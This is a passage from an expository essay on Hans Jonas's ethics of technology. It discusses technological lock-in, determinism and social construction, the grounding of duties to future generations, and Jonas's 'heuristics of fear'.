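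Chance decides which technology reaches the threshold. Until one does, each arrival raises or lowers A's lead by one, like the running difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. That difference eventually reaches any limit, so lock-in always happens in this model. If the same numbers apply to the people who prefer A, the two outcomes are equally likely at the start, and lock-in takes 36 arrivals on average. But if the first three users all prefer A, the odds are three to one that A takes the whole market.

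Arthur (1983) concluded in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that nobody can predict the winner from knowledge of supply and demand, because small early events don't average out. He also concluded that the outcome becomes hard to change by ordinary policy. With the numbers above, winning back a user who prefers B would take a subsidy of just over 2 units when A leads by 6, but more than 50 when A leads by 30.

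The result may also be worse for everybody, even though each person chose sensibly. Suppose all users have the same tastes. A is worth 10 units to its first user and gains 1 unit for every ten adopters, while B is worth 4 units to its first user and gains 3 for every ten. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. After fifty adoptions, A is worth 15 units to the next person, but B would have been worth 19 if the first fifty had chosen it instead. No single early user had any reason to start with B.

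Much of this depends on the model's assumptions. If the value of fellow users levels off at 8 units in total, a person who prefers B by 10 never switches, and both technologies survive. Arthur's users also cannot wait, make agreements with one another, or choose neither A nor B. The last restriction matters most for Jonas, who worried about whether people can do without a technology. The model can be extended to allow that choice. If someone would rather have no telephone and values owning one at minus 10, but each person she knows who has one adds 2 to its value, she will want one when more than five of them have telephones. She will want one sooner if the others stop writing letters. This extension is closer to Jonas's account of how new purposes turn into needs, but it applies only to technologies that become more useful as other people adopt them.

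The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, though economists disagree about what it proves. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. As a result, he argued, a design from the 1870s had outlasted better ones. As evidence that a better layout existed, he cited the one August Dvorak patented in 1936 and US Navy experiments in which the gains in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

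Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990) that the Navy's comparison was badly controlled, and they suspected that Dvorak, who served as a Navy officer, had been involved in it. They put more trust in a 1956 study for the US government, in which ten typists trained for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to match their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak layout. These typists then improved more slowly than others who spent the same time practising on QWERTY. The evidence that QWERTY is inefficient is weak, though IIASA still presents its inefficiency as fact.

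Jonas's argument does not depend on QWERTY being inefficient, since he asked whether people could still change course, and the keyboard has certainly lasted. Liebowitz and Margolis make a wider point that counts more against him. If an alternative is much better, somebody can usually make money by helping people switch, as record companies did with the compact disc. Lock-in should then be strongest where the benefits of switching go to people who cannot pay for it. These include future generations, whom Jonas had in mind but neither side in the keyboard dispute discussed.

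### Rivalry between states

Lock-in explains why people keep a technology, but Jonas also claimed that they are under constant pressure to adopt the next one. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for this pressure called military–economic adaptationism, which resembles natural selection applied to whole societies.

Societies differ in which technologies they adopt and how they organise themselves to use them. Some of these choices make a society richer or stronger in war. In a competitive world, weaker societies lose territory, trade or independence, or copy stronger ones to avoid such losses. In the long run, the surviving societies are mostly those that adopted powerful technologies, whether or not their members liked the way of life that came with them. Nobody has to intend this result. People in each society may argue and choose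 freely, but they do not control the penalties that some choices carry.

Japan after 1853 is a good example of how technologies become hard to stop. When American warships arrived to demand trade, the Japanese saw that they could not resist. Within a few decades, a new government had built railways, shipyards and a conscript army with modern weapons, and had abolished the samurai class. The Japanese chose these changes, but they did so because they had seen what European powers were doing to China.

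There is also statistical evidence from Milner and Solstad, who studied how quickly countries adopted new technologies over about two hundred years in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that leaders promote new technology to avoid attack or coercion by other countries. They found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, a condition they take to mean more competition. These data cannot rule out every other cause, because many things changed in the periods when power was more evenly spread, but the finding is what we would expect if Dafoe's argument is right. It also implies that the pressure to adopt technology rises and falls with international politics, which supports reading Jonas as describing a conditional compulsion.

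Dafoe's mechanism covers less than Jonas's account. It applies to technologies that add to military or economic strength, such as steel and computers, but hardly to cosmetic surgery. It also works slowly, and a rich or remote country can ignore it for a long time. The reasoning can become circular if one concludes that a technology made its adopters stronger just because it spread. To avoid this, one has to measure the advantage separately from the spread, as military historians can do with some weapons.

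### Early ignorance and late control

Earlier in his argument, Jonas noticed that people are freest at the beginning, when they know least. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, framed this as a dilemma in *The social control of technology* (1980). He argued that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet tell what harm it will do. Once the harm is visible, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

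The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology is still changing, and that many of its effects come only from use on a large scale. So there may be nothing to find at the early stage, however carefully anyone investigates. The widespread use that makes the effects visible also creates jobs, investments and habits that make the technology harder to control.

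Leaded petrol illustrates how a technology can become hard to stop. Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1923 because it stopped engines from knocking. People already knew that lead was poisonous, and several workers died making the additive. But nobody could yet show what small amounts of lead in exhaust fumes would do to children over many years. By the time researchers could, manufacturers had designed engines that needed the additive, refineries had planned around it, and hundreds of millions of drivers owned those engines. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

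In this example, a cautious government could still have demanded better tests in 1923 because it had a warning. The dilemma is much worse without one, but it is easy to overstate. People usually know something about a technology early on and can usually still exert some control over it later, so the severity of the dilemma has to be judged for each technology.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma left people helpless, although it sounds fatalistic without his remedy. He doubted that people would ever get much better at prediction, so he recommended choosing technologies that they could correct later. That means favouring small units, short construction times and several competing designs. His advice assumes that people can discover a mistake before its effects are permanent, and Jonas feared that they might not when the effects are planetary. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge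 and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but rarely engage deeply with his work.

### The bicycle and the case for social construction

These arguments all start from a technology that already has a more or less definite form. In the 1980s a group of sociologists objected that this hides most of the choices that gave it that form. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) used the history of the bicycle to make this case.

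Pinch and Bijker thought that old bicycles seem to progress steadily towards the modern one only in hindsight. In the 1870s the leading machine was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing, whose riders were "young men of means and nerve." They used it for sport, and it worked very well for them because a larger front wheel meant more speed. The danger of falling was part of the appeal. Other people saw it differently. Women were not supposed to ride it, and an advice column of 1885 told one young lady that cycling might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Anti-cyclists threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels.

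Pinch and Bijker used the term "relevant social group" for people who share an understanding of what an object is and what is wrong with it. A feature counts as a problem only if it is a problem for some group. Bicycle makers then tried many solutions, including tricycles, high-wheeled Ordinaries with the saddle further back, and low-wheeled machines with a chain to the rear wheel. In *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993), the sociologist Paul Rosen asked how one of these designs came to be seen as "the bicycle" while people abandoned the others.

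According to Pinch and Bijker, the design of the safety bicycle took nineteen years to settle, from 1879 to 1898. The air-filled tyre shows how untidy the process was. John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, but UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, reports that few people liked it. It was ugly and troublesome, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. They accepted the tyre when they discovered that it made them faster. The disagreement ended because an important group had found a new reason to want the tyre, not because the tyre had changed. By 1898, people took for granted that a "safety bicycle" was a low machine with a diamond frame, rear chain and air tyres.

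If this is right, a technology has no single path that its makers must follow, and Ellul was wrong to think that people simply take the more efficient of two methods. A later episode in the bicycle's history also counts against him. In the early 1930s, riders on recumbents, which have the rider lean back with the pedals in front, beat the best riders on ordinary bicycles. In 1934 the international cycling union excluded recumbents from its races, and most cyclists never took them up.

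The same holds for larger technologies. Understanding Society's *Technological inevitability* (2008) cites a comparative study of railway policy in the United States, Britain and France, where governments and companies used the same invention in quite different ways. It also argues that other institutions could have solved the business problems of nineteenth-century Chicago about as well as its grain elevators and futures markets did.

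One reply to the constructivists is that such cases concern the form a technology takes, not whether people adopt it. The United States, Britain and France had different railway policies, but all three built railways. Dafoe generalizes this point. He thinks constructivists are mostly right about short periods and particular designs, while determinists have a better case over long periods and whole societies, where competition has had time to take effect. Jonas can accept nearly everything in the bicycle study, because his claim was about the technological enterprise as a whole. But if people can choose between very different kinds of railway, they may be able to choose a less harmful kind, and in many cases that would be enough control.

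Hughes would have answered that the bicycle study covers only the early years. Pinch and Bijker stop at about the point where everyone takes the design for granted, which is when he would expect momentum to build. The exclusion of recumbents supports his view as much as theirs, since by 1934 cyclists had a settled idea of a bicycle and an organisation to defend it. He didn't see the two approaches as opposed, and The New Atlantis' *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* notes that he edited a well-known 1987 collection with Bijker and Pinch.

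Other critics say that the constructivists leave out power. Langdon Winner complained in 1993 that they study the groups who helped shape a technology but overlook the people who had no say, and also how the finished technology affected people's lives. Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002), wanted the analysis to include the structures that give some groups more influence than others. The hydrogenation case supports this objection. German motorists were a relevant group, but only Farben and the economics ministry negotiated the agreement of December 1933.

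The historian Melvin Kranzberg summed up the disagreement in a 1986 essay. His colleague Lynn White had said that a new device opens a door but doesn't compel anyone to go through it. Kranzberg asked who decides which doors to open, whether the corridor beyond guides people's steps, and whether they can turn back, but he admitted that historians did not know.

### Which parts of Jonas's account have support

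The best-supported part of Jonas's account is his claim that each step changes the conditions for the next choice, so people are less free to stop than they were to begin. Hughes showed this for a company, and Arthur showed how it could happen among users who never meet. Collingridge explained why warnings tend to come after people have lost this freedom. But in all of these cases, changing course gets harder without becoming impossible, and people can still do it with enough money and effort.

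Dafoe's argument, with Milner and Solstad's figures, supports two other claims: that techniques spread because rivals would fall behind without them, and that competition and war press people to take the next step. It is not evidence about the other pressures Jonas listed, such as population growth and the upkeep of cities. Hughes's chemists are a clear example of people finding new purposes for the means they have, but a weaker example of those purposes turning into needs, because motorists could buy imported petrol for less.

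Two of Jonas's claims have no support in this work. One is that there is always more to discover. Arthur's model does not address this, because its users choose between two existing technologies. The other is that technology's success and prestige crowd out the rest of human life. None of these writers tried to test that, and Farben's managers persisted with petrol even though it was losing money.

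Jonas's conclusion, that the makers of technology carry on a process whose direction none of them chose, has only partial support. Arthur's users end up with a result that nobody chose, but Farben's managers knew what they wanted and went to Hitler to get it. No one has shown that the mechanisms form a single process, and they sometimes work against each other. Simon Fraser University's *Momentum* describes how American carmakers stayed committed to large vehicles and predicts that Toyota will profit from their mistake. In that case, competition favors a company that departed from the course on which momentum kept its rivals.

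## Why would we owe anything to people who do not yet exist?

Jonas thought that people now alive have a duty to keep human life possible in the distant future, because technology has given them the power to end it. But people who do not exist yet cannot claim anything or give anything back. According to Theis, Jonas conceded in 1979 that a duty toward them is hard to justify, and perhaps impossible to justify without religion. He still tried, basing the duty on the claim that nature contains purposes and therefore value. He considered it a duty to ensure that human beings exist at all, rather than a duty to particular future people.

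### Four versions of one rule

In the 1972 lecture, Jonas worded his rule, the imperative of responsibility, in four ways. The positive version is to act so that the effects of one's action "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life." The negative version is to avoid effects that are "destructive of the future possibility of such life." The third is simpler: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." The fourth is a demand to include "the future wholeness of Man among the objects of your will."

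Jonas treats these four versions as the same rule, but their requirements differ slightly. Suppose farmers use up the phosphate rock that is easy to mine. Later people could still live if they found a substitute, so the farmers have not destroyed the possibility of human life, which is all the negative version forbids. It is less clear that they have followed the positive version, because the permanence of human life now depends on a discovery that may never come. The third version leaves out the word "genuine", so a humanity that survived in a drugged stupor would satisfy it. The fourth is about what people aim at, so a government that left the planet habitable by luck would satisfy the other three but not this one.

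All four formulations of Jonas's imperative set a minimum. They do not require anyone to make the future as good as possible, and they do not cover lying or theft. Buddeberg (2017), in *Verantwortung nach Hans Jonas*, finds the imperative incomplete as a moral principle because most decisions do not threaten humanity's survival. But Jonas meant it as an addition to the old rules of justice, charity and honesty.

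### Why Kant's test does not produce it

Jonas modelled his wording on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on policies they could will everyone to follow. Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and he could not borrow, so his policy would defeat itself.

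Suppose the people alive today decide to live as well as they can, even if nobody can live on earth after them. They can all follow this policy, and it works for each of them. Jonas argued that there is no contradiction in the idea that humanity will one day end, or that present people will sacrifice the existence of later generations for their own happiness. Kant's test applies to how rational agents in an existing community may behave, but it cannot establish that there must always be such a community.

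Jonas reads Kant rather narrowly. Kant also ruled out some policies that people can imagine without contradiction but cannot reasonably want, such as never helping anyone, because everyone needs help at some time. Perhaps the last generation could not reasonably want to grow old with nobody younger to look after it. But this objection depends on that generation's needs, and it would disappear if they found another way to be cared for. The sociologist Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, also points out that Kant called it a crime against human nature to keep later generations from deciding matters for themselves. That remark assumes there will be later generations, so Jonas's main point against Kant seems correct.

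Jonas saw another difference between the two rules. Kant's test requires only thought, since the borrower imagines everyone copying him and the real consequences do not matter. Jonas had in mind the actions of whole societies, which do spread and add up, so applying his imperative requires a forecast of their consequences.

### Responsibility as care

Responsibility often means liability for past deeds. A driver who knocks down a wall is responsible for it in the sense that she caused the damage and must pay for it. Jonas accepted this kind of responsibility, but it could not support his ethics, because the present generation would be dead before anyone could hold it liable for ruining the earth.

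Jonas relied instead on responsibility as care for what lies in one's power. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers before anything goes wrong, because they may need help and she can give it. As Theis explains, Jonas thought this kind of duty begins with the thing in need of care, whose claim to exist or flourish obliges whoever has power over it.

This kind of responsibility does not have to be mutual. Many duties are part of an exchange, such as when I respect your property and expect you to respect mine. If all duties were like that, we could owe nothing to people born 300 years from now, because they can do nothing for us. Jonas replied that we already recognise a duty that does not depend on getting anything in return, the duty of parents to their child.

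Parents do not negotiate their responsibility with a baby, and they cannot resign from it. It covers the whole child, from her food to her character, and it continues day and night because the child's life is continuous. It also extends to the future, since parents are raising someone who will one day be responsible for herself. They have a further reason to care for the child because they brought her into the world unable to keep herself alive.

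Jonas's other model is the statesman, who chooses his responsibility by seeking power, exercises it through institutions, and cares mostly for strangers. Jonas thought the statesman still resembles a parent, because he must look after the whole life of the community continuously and with an eye to its future. But Jonas also saw an important difference. A parent's task ends when the child grows up, whereas a society never reaches adulthood, so the statesman cannot aim at a finished condition. Jonas gave him the more modest duty to do nothing that would prevent others like him from appearing later. Theis finds this account of the statesman so general that it is almost trivial, and Jonas does say very little about what a minister should do when citizens' interests conflict.

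Jonas's most famous example is the newborn child, whose "mere breathing", he wrote, "uncontradictably addresses an ought to the world around". He meant that anyone who sees the child and understands its condition can see that somebody ought to take care of it. They can still refuse, since Jonas insisted that human beings are free to turn away from their duties, and people in many societies have abandoned infants.

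The newborn is a convincing example of responsibility without exchange, but it does not answer the question about people who do not yet exist, because the baby is already there. Jonas agreed that a child has no right to exist before it exists. Parents are fully responsible for the child they have, but they do not owe it to anyone to have another. Jonas therefore needed a separate argument that there should be human beings in the future, and he looked for it in his philosophy of nature.

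### From purposes in nature to a duty

Jonas's argument starts with purposes. A hammer's purpose belongs to the person who made it or uses it. A court of law is a little different, because it works only if its judges themselves act for the sake of justice. A woman walking to a friend's house moves her own legs for her own purpose. A cat can't state a plan, but it crouches in order to spring and springs in order to eat. Jonas extended this series down to processes such as digestion, which involve no awareness. Human beings evolved from simpler organisms, and he thought purpose could not have appeared in them if nature had contained nothing like it before.

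The claim that nature contains purposes is plausible in a modest sense for living things. Chernilo explains that for Jonas an organism stays alive only by constantly exchanging its matter with its surroundings, so unlike a stone, it has to act to keep existing. But a biologist can describe an organism without saying that purposes cause anything. Theis quotes the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who thought that coded information in an organism can guide a process toward an end. Evolution doesn't show that purpose was there all along either, since new properties can arise from parts that lack them, as wetness arises from water molecules that are not themselves wet. Jonas wavered about whether purpose existed before life. In 1979 he allowed that life might have begun by pure chance, but he later wrote that matter had been latent subjectivity from the start. He would have done better to keep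 to the claim about organisms, which is all his ethics requires.

He then argued that anything with a purpose also has values, because it can succeed or fail at achieving that purpose. Rain is good for a plant and drought is bad for it, whether or not a human is there to judge. This also seems right, but it establishes only what is good for a particular creature. Human blood is good for the parasite that causes malaria, but nobody concludes from this that people ought to supply it.

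To establish a duty, Jonas had to show that something is good in itself, not just good for somebody. He proposed the capacity to have purposes. He said we grasp "with intuitive certainty" that a world with purposes is infinitely superior to one without, and he called this an ontological axiom, meaning a truth about what exists that he could not derive from anything more basic. He also argued that anyone who denies it is in an odd position, because they deny it for a purpose.

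This is the weakest point in the argument. A committee can work to dissolve itself, and a pessimist can, without contradiction, want all striving to end because it brings suffering. Even if each of us must value our own purposes, it does not follow that purposes are valuable wherever they occur. Jonas knew he had not proved the axiom. Theis points to a footnote in which Jonas admits that his argument is somewhat *ad hominem*, because it exploits the reader's spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives.

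Finally, Jonas connected value with power. Other creatures keep life going without having to decide to, but human beings are free and can destroy it. According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, this is how Jonas gets from what ought to be to what people ought to do. Vulnerable and valuable beings have come within human power, and people know it, so those beings' claim to exist becomes a duty for people. If something is good and only you can save it, you plausibly have some reason to do so, but power alone cannot show how strong that reason is, or what to do when saving one good thing means losing another.

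Jonas also had to explain why humanity should come first. If purposes are what matter, a planet without people might contain more of them, because other species would no longer lose their habitats to farms and cities. He answered that only human beings can take responsibility for anything. *Sacrifice and Repentance as Self-Restraint* quotes his conclusion that the possibility of responsibility in the world "is of all objects of responsibility the first." In his view, people must therefore preserve humanity, because without it no one would be left to look after anything else.

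This argument is somewhat circular. A person who makes a promise must keep it, but she has no duty to make promises so that promise-keeping will continue. Similarly, responsible beings might have many duties while they exist without having a duty to ensure that responsible beings always exist. Jonas would say that the world loses something of immense value when the last of them dies. That may well be true, but then the duty rests on the axiom about value, and responsibility adds little to it. He came close to admitting this when he called the imperative "groundless itself" and said that it rests on the bare fact that humanity has come into existence.

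### Can an "is" yield an "ought"?

The usual objection to Jonas is that he derives what people ought to do from a description of what exists. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that moral writers slip from "is" statements to "ought" statements without explaining how. The fact that organisms struggle to survive does not imply that anyone ought to help them, unless one adds the premise that their survival is good. G. E. Moore made a related complaint in *Principia Ethica* (1903), arguing that identifying goodness with a natural property is a mistake, which he called the naturalistic fallacy.

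Jonas replied that the objection depends on a particular view of nature. As the Center for Humans and Nature presents his reply, if nature is only matter in motion, with no value in it, then no description of nature can establish what we ought to do. But that view came from seventeenth-century science, and Jonas thought that leaving purposes out of a scientific method does not show that they are missing from the world. He added that the newborn child is a plain case in which "is" and "ought" coincide, and that this one case is enough to refute the rule that an "ought" can never follow from an "is."

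The reply is partly fair. Someone who insists that facts never include values has taken a position about the world, and Jonas is entitled to dispute it. But Hume's point is about reasoning and would hold in any universe, because an argument cannot establish a duty unless its premises include something about value or duty. Jonas meets this requirement with his axiom that purpose is better than purposelessness, so he did not commit a simple fallacy. However, his conclusion is no more certain than the axiom, which he supported only by intuition. His example of the newborn doesn't change this, because a critic can say that when we see a helpless baby, we already believe, as nearly everyone does, that people should help the helpless.

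Lawrence Vogel, an American philosopher who edited a collection of Jonas's late essays, defended the attempt to ground ethics in nature. In "Does Environmental Ethics Need a Metaphysical Grounding?" (1995), he took seriously Jonas's fear that without such a basis, concern for posterity is only a preference that not everyone shares. Vogel also stressed that Jonas's ethics does not require belief in God. Jonas did tell a religious myth in which God gives up all power so that the world can exist, and leaves the outcome in human hands. But *Sacrifice and Repentance as Self-Restraint* argues that he offered the myth only as a hypothesis, and in the 1972 lecture Jonas said that ethics must rest on reason because it can no longer call on religion for help.

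Theis is less sure that the two can be separated so neatly, and suspects that Jonas's idea of the true human being draws a good deal on the biblical teaching that God made man in his own image. Vogel's defence shows why someone would want the metaphysics to be true, but that is not evidence for it. People who reject the metaphysics can still think, as most do, that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss, but they have to start from that judgement without the support Jonas hoped to give it.

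### Apel's alternative

The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017) agreed with Jonas about the danger but wanted to justify the duty without a theory of nature. He helped found discourse ethics, the attempt to derive moral rules from what people must accept when they argue seriously. Someone who tries to convince others with reasons treats them as equals whose objections count. If he then claims to owe nobody a reason, he contradicts what he is doing. Apel concluded that everyone who can argue shares responsibility for finding common problems and solving them through discussion.

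Buddeberg, who prefers this approach, explains how it differs from Jonas's. Apel thought the age needed only a wider use of principles that had always been valid, not a new ethics. He doubted that people could *feel* responsible for the remote effects of what millions of them do together, so he wanted to rely on reason where Jonas relied partly on feeling. He also thought that people had already changed their surroundings too much to preserve humanity without further technical and social progress.

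Apel objected mainly to using the parent and child as a model, because if responsibility runs in one direction only, the people who take charge of the future may treat everyone else as children. He also noticed that the wording of the imperative does not forbid sacrificing some people now alive to secure humanity's survival. Jonas certainly did not want that, and he said that responsibility is mutual in a broad sense, since everyone who cares for others has also been cared for. But he did not write a protection against such sacrifices into the imperative.

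Discourse ethics explains better than Jonas does how many people can share responsibility. Jonas spoke of what "we" must do, meaning the whole of technical civilisation, but Buddeberg objects that humanity as such does not decide or act. In Apel's discourse ethics, nobody has to bear the responsibility alone, because each person's part is to join in the arguments and help build the institutions through which people can control their collective actions.

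Discourse ethics has more trouble with people who do not exist, because they cannot take part in any discussion. Living people can speak for them, but only if they have already decided that future people count. If everyone alive freely agreed to have no children, they would exclude nobody from the discussion, so it is hard to see whom they would wrong. Apel answered that anyone who argues looks forward to an ideal community in which all can take part on equal terms, and must therefore want the real human community to survive and improve. But a person can argue sincerely without caring whether argument continues after their own death. Apel thus needs a premise about the worth of a continuing community of reasoners, which is fairly close to Jonas's premise about the worth of beings who can be responsible.

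### The non-identity problem

In 1984, the year *The Imperative of Responsibility* came out in English, the British philosopher Derek Parfit published *Reasons and Persons*. It contains a puzzle, the non-identity problem, that affects nearly every claim about harm to future generations. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Any large change in how people live also changes who meets whom and when they have children, and after a century or two it will have changed who exists. Parfit asked how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

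Imagine a government that chooses a cheap source of energy and buries the radioactive waste where earthquakes may one day release it. Several centuries later, an earthquake does, and the radiation kills thousands of people at about the age of forty. Their lives were worth living until then, and if the government had chosen the safer policy, other people would have been born instead of them. So the policy seems not to have been worse for them, and it is hard to say whom the government harmed. Parfit still thought such choices were wrong. He concluded that they must be wrong for some reason other than making particular people worse off, but he did not find a principle that satisfied him.

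Jonas partly avoids the problem, because his duty does not depend on there being a victim. Chernilo quotes him as saying that it concerns not "the future of human individuals" but "the idea of Man". On Jonas's view, people who cause humanity to die out do wrong even though no later people exist to complain. They also do wrong if they leave behind a humanity no longer capable of a genuinely human life. Jonas said that no one should allow a condition of later people that contradicts the reason there should be people at all. He did not have to show that these people would have been better off under another policy.

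But the waste in Parfit's example kills thousands rather than everyone, and the survivors go on living recognisably human lives, so the imperative doesn't forbid it. Much of what people fear from a changing climate, such as flooded towns and failed harvests, would likewise cause great suffering without ending humanity. For these harms, Jonas would have to fall back on ordinary justice or on his model of the parent, and there the non-identity problem returns. A duty to ensure that humanity exists also doesn't specify how many people there should be, so a few thousand on a damaged planet might be enough to satisfy it.

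A duty to future people can also conflict with the needs of people who are poor now. Chernilo asks how much the living must give up so that later people can govern their own lives, when many of the living cannot govern theirs. For a country without reliable electricity, burning coal may be the quickest way out of a poverty that is hardly compatible with a fully human life. Jonas gives no threshold for deciding such a case. The duty he describes is unconditional, so it could override every claim of living people that conflicts with it.

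### What counts as "genuine" human life?

Without the word "genuine", the imperative would only require us to keep the species alive. Jonas wanted more than that, but he never defined the word. Theis lists phrases from the book, such as "true man" and "man as man", and finds that readers can only guess roughly what they mean.

In the lecture, Jonas said that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness always outweighs happiness, and even if immorality outweighs morality. This is hard to accept, since it seems to require people to bring children into a world they expect to be mostly miserable. But he thought that people had to preserve humanity's ability to choose, regret and improve, which even a wretched and quarrelsome humanity still has.

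By the same standard, a contented population might fail. Jonas asked whether society should produce happiness by stimulating the brain directly, without the person achieving or enjoying anything. He also imagined firms using such methods to make their employees work better. He objected to these methods even if they were voluntary and had no side effects. Each time people replace a human way of dealing with a problem with a mechanism, he said, they move "from responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems." That is too sweeping, because an antidepressant also works by a mechanism and may give a patient back the ability to run her own life. It would be better to ask whether a treatment leaves people more or less able to judge and act for themselves.

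One can therefore read "genuine" narrowly, as the continued capacity for responsibility. Jonas supports this reading when he writes that what matters most is "to keep open the horizon of possibilities," rather than to preserve a particular image of man. On this reading, the imperative leaves later people free to live in ways that would shock us. It also requires that humanity as a whole keep this capacity, not that every person have it. Otherwise it would exclude newborns, who cannot yet be responsible for anything, and people with severe mental disabilities.

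At other times he seems to have counted mortality and an unplanned genetic inheritance as part of human life too. The imperative might then forbid greatly lengthening life or genetically redesigning children, even if the resulting people were as responsible as anyone now living. The argument from responsibility does not support such a ban, so Jonas would have needed to show that these features matter in themselves. In the lecture he only raised the question.

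Jonas asked who the "image-makers" in genetic engineering would be, and what standards and knowledge would guide them. Theis puts the same question to Jonas, and worries that an unspecified ideal of the true human being could become an ideology. Jonas was alert to this danger when other people claimed to know. In a passage on eugenics that Buddeberg quotes, he said that claiming to know which human types to breed should disqualify a person.

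The remark, applied to his own ethics, favours the narrow reading. If no one is entitled to say what human beings should become, the present generation should avoid settling the matter for its descendants. But somebody still has to judge whether a given drug or genetic change would settle it, and reasonable people will disagree. Jonas thought they could begin without a complete definition, because people learn what they value in human life chiefly when they see it threatened. He therefore advised them to start by imagining what they could lose.

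## How should we decide when the outcome cannot be foreseen?

Jonas argued that when forecasts disagree and humanity itself is at stake, people should act on the bad forecast. He called his method the heuristics of fear (a heuristic is a procedure for finding something out). The method has two parts, and a reader can accept the first without the second. People first imagine a loss to learn what they value. When they decide, they give the forecast of that loss priority over the forecast of a gain.

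### Learning from what we dread

Jonas thought that evil is easier to recognise than good. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he wrote, and concluded that moral philosophers should consult people's fears before their wishes. He thought people might never have noticed that life is sacred if nobody had ever killed, or that truthfulness is valuable if nobody had ever lied.

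Any harm from a new technology is still in the future, so there are no victims to learn from. Jonas therefore set out two duties, which *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) describes in detail. The first is to work out what the distant effects of our actions might be, and for this Jonas wanted a new science of prediction, a "comparative futurology." The second is to let ourselves be moved by the prospect of those effects. Thomas Hobbes had built his political theory on the fear of violent death, which people feel instinctively. But nobody instinctively fears for people who will live 300 years from now, because we will not share their fate, so Jonas asked his readers to cultivate a "spiritual sort of fear" on their behalf.

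We can learn what we value from an imagined disaster even if it is unlikely. Jonas mentioned Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a government keeps its citizens happy with conditioning and drugs. Even if no government could ever build such a society, a reader who recoils from it learns that she wants something besides contentment. As Dinneen explains, Jonas held that a moral principle found this way is certain, although the forecast that led to it is only a guess.

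That gives revulsion too much weight. Many people once recoiled from vaccination and from fertilising human eggs in a laboratory, and most people now accept both. Horror may come from a threat to something valuable or merely from something unfamiliar, and to tell which, we have to say what would be lost. Jonas partly conceded this when he called the heuristics of fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for the good, but not the last word. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, adds that Jonas never meant fear to justify his imperative, which rests on his theory of value in nature.

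Another worry is that frightened people give up. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled over 200 experimental comparisons and found that frightening messages do, on average, change what people think and do, and more so when they also explain what can be done. Most of these messages concerned the listener's own health, so the findings are weak evidence about fear for distant generations. Jonas did not want fear to paralyse anyone. According to Franzini Tibaldeo, he offered it as a counterweight to hope. He accepted that in some periods people need encouragement to be daring, but wrote, "Ours is not one of them." His case therefore rests partly on a judgement about the late twentieth century, which a reader could dispute while accepting his method.

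### Why the bad forecast comes first

Jonas defended the second part of his method partly on the grounds that a large change has many more ways to go wrong than to go right. Evolution makes small changes and discards most of them, so its mistakes are local and there is time to recover. Engineers who change something everywhere at once give up that protection. Jonas also relied on his claim about momentum, since people who find out late that the good forecast was mistaken may no longer be free to turn back. Finally, he argued that what evolution has already produced, including beings who can tell good from bad, is so valuable an inheritance that no hardship among those who have it could justify risking its loss.

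An obvious objection is that predictions of disaster have a poor record. Thomas Malthus warned in 1798 that population would outrun the food supply, and farmers have since fed several times as many people as lived then. In *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, Tiarsmith (2013) considers an optimist who concludes that some future invention will save us again, and answers that it is reckless to consume more than the earth can sustain while counting on an invention nobody has made. The record is some evidence against new predictions of disaster, especially about food. But it is much weaker evidence about a disaster that would end humanity, because no generation could look back on a record that included one.

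A different sceptic says that since we can never be certain that an action will end humanity, we are never obliged to avoid it. Tiarsmith replies with an idea from Hannah Arendt, Jonas's friend, who thought that people can bear to act without knowing the consequences because others can forgive them. If humanity ended, nobody would be left to forgive. This is a striking way to describe the stakes, but the sceptic makes a simpler mistake, which is to assume that an obligation to avoid a harm requires certainty that it will happen. We blame a driver for overtaking on a blind bend even if the road turns out to be clear.

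### What may people stake?

In the same chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas examined what he called the element of wager in human action. Nobody fully controls the results of what they do, so every action is partly a bet. Jonas allowed that people may bet what belongs to them, even their own lives. Betting what belongs to others is harder to justify, but a complete ban would make it impossible to act at all, since even driving to work puts pedestrians at some risk. Jonas therefore accepted that people may stake some of what belongs to others, and asked whether anyone may ever stake all of it.

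Jonas thought a statesman may, in exceptional cases, stake everything that others have. Tiarsmith gives his example of a leader who takes his country into a war that might destroy it, because the alternative is some terrible evil. The leader can reasonably suppose that his citizens would agree, since they would lose about as much by not fighting. The University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas Textblatt SS 2018* (2018), a sheet of readings for students, prints the German sentence in which Jonas limits this exception to warding off the greatest evil and rules out taking such a risk to bring about the greatest good. Jonas thought this excluded the great ventures of technology, because people undertake them to improve on what they have already achieved, not to save what exists or end something unbearable.

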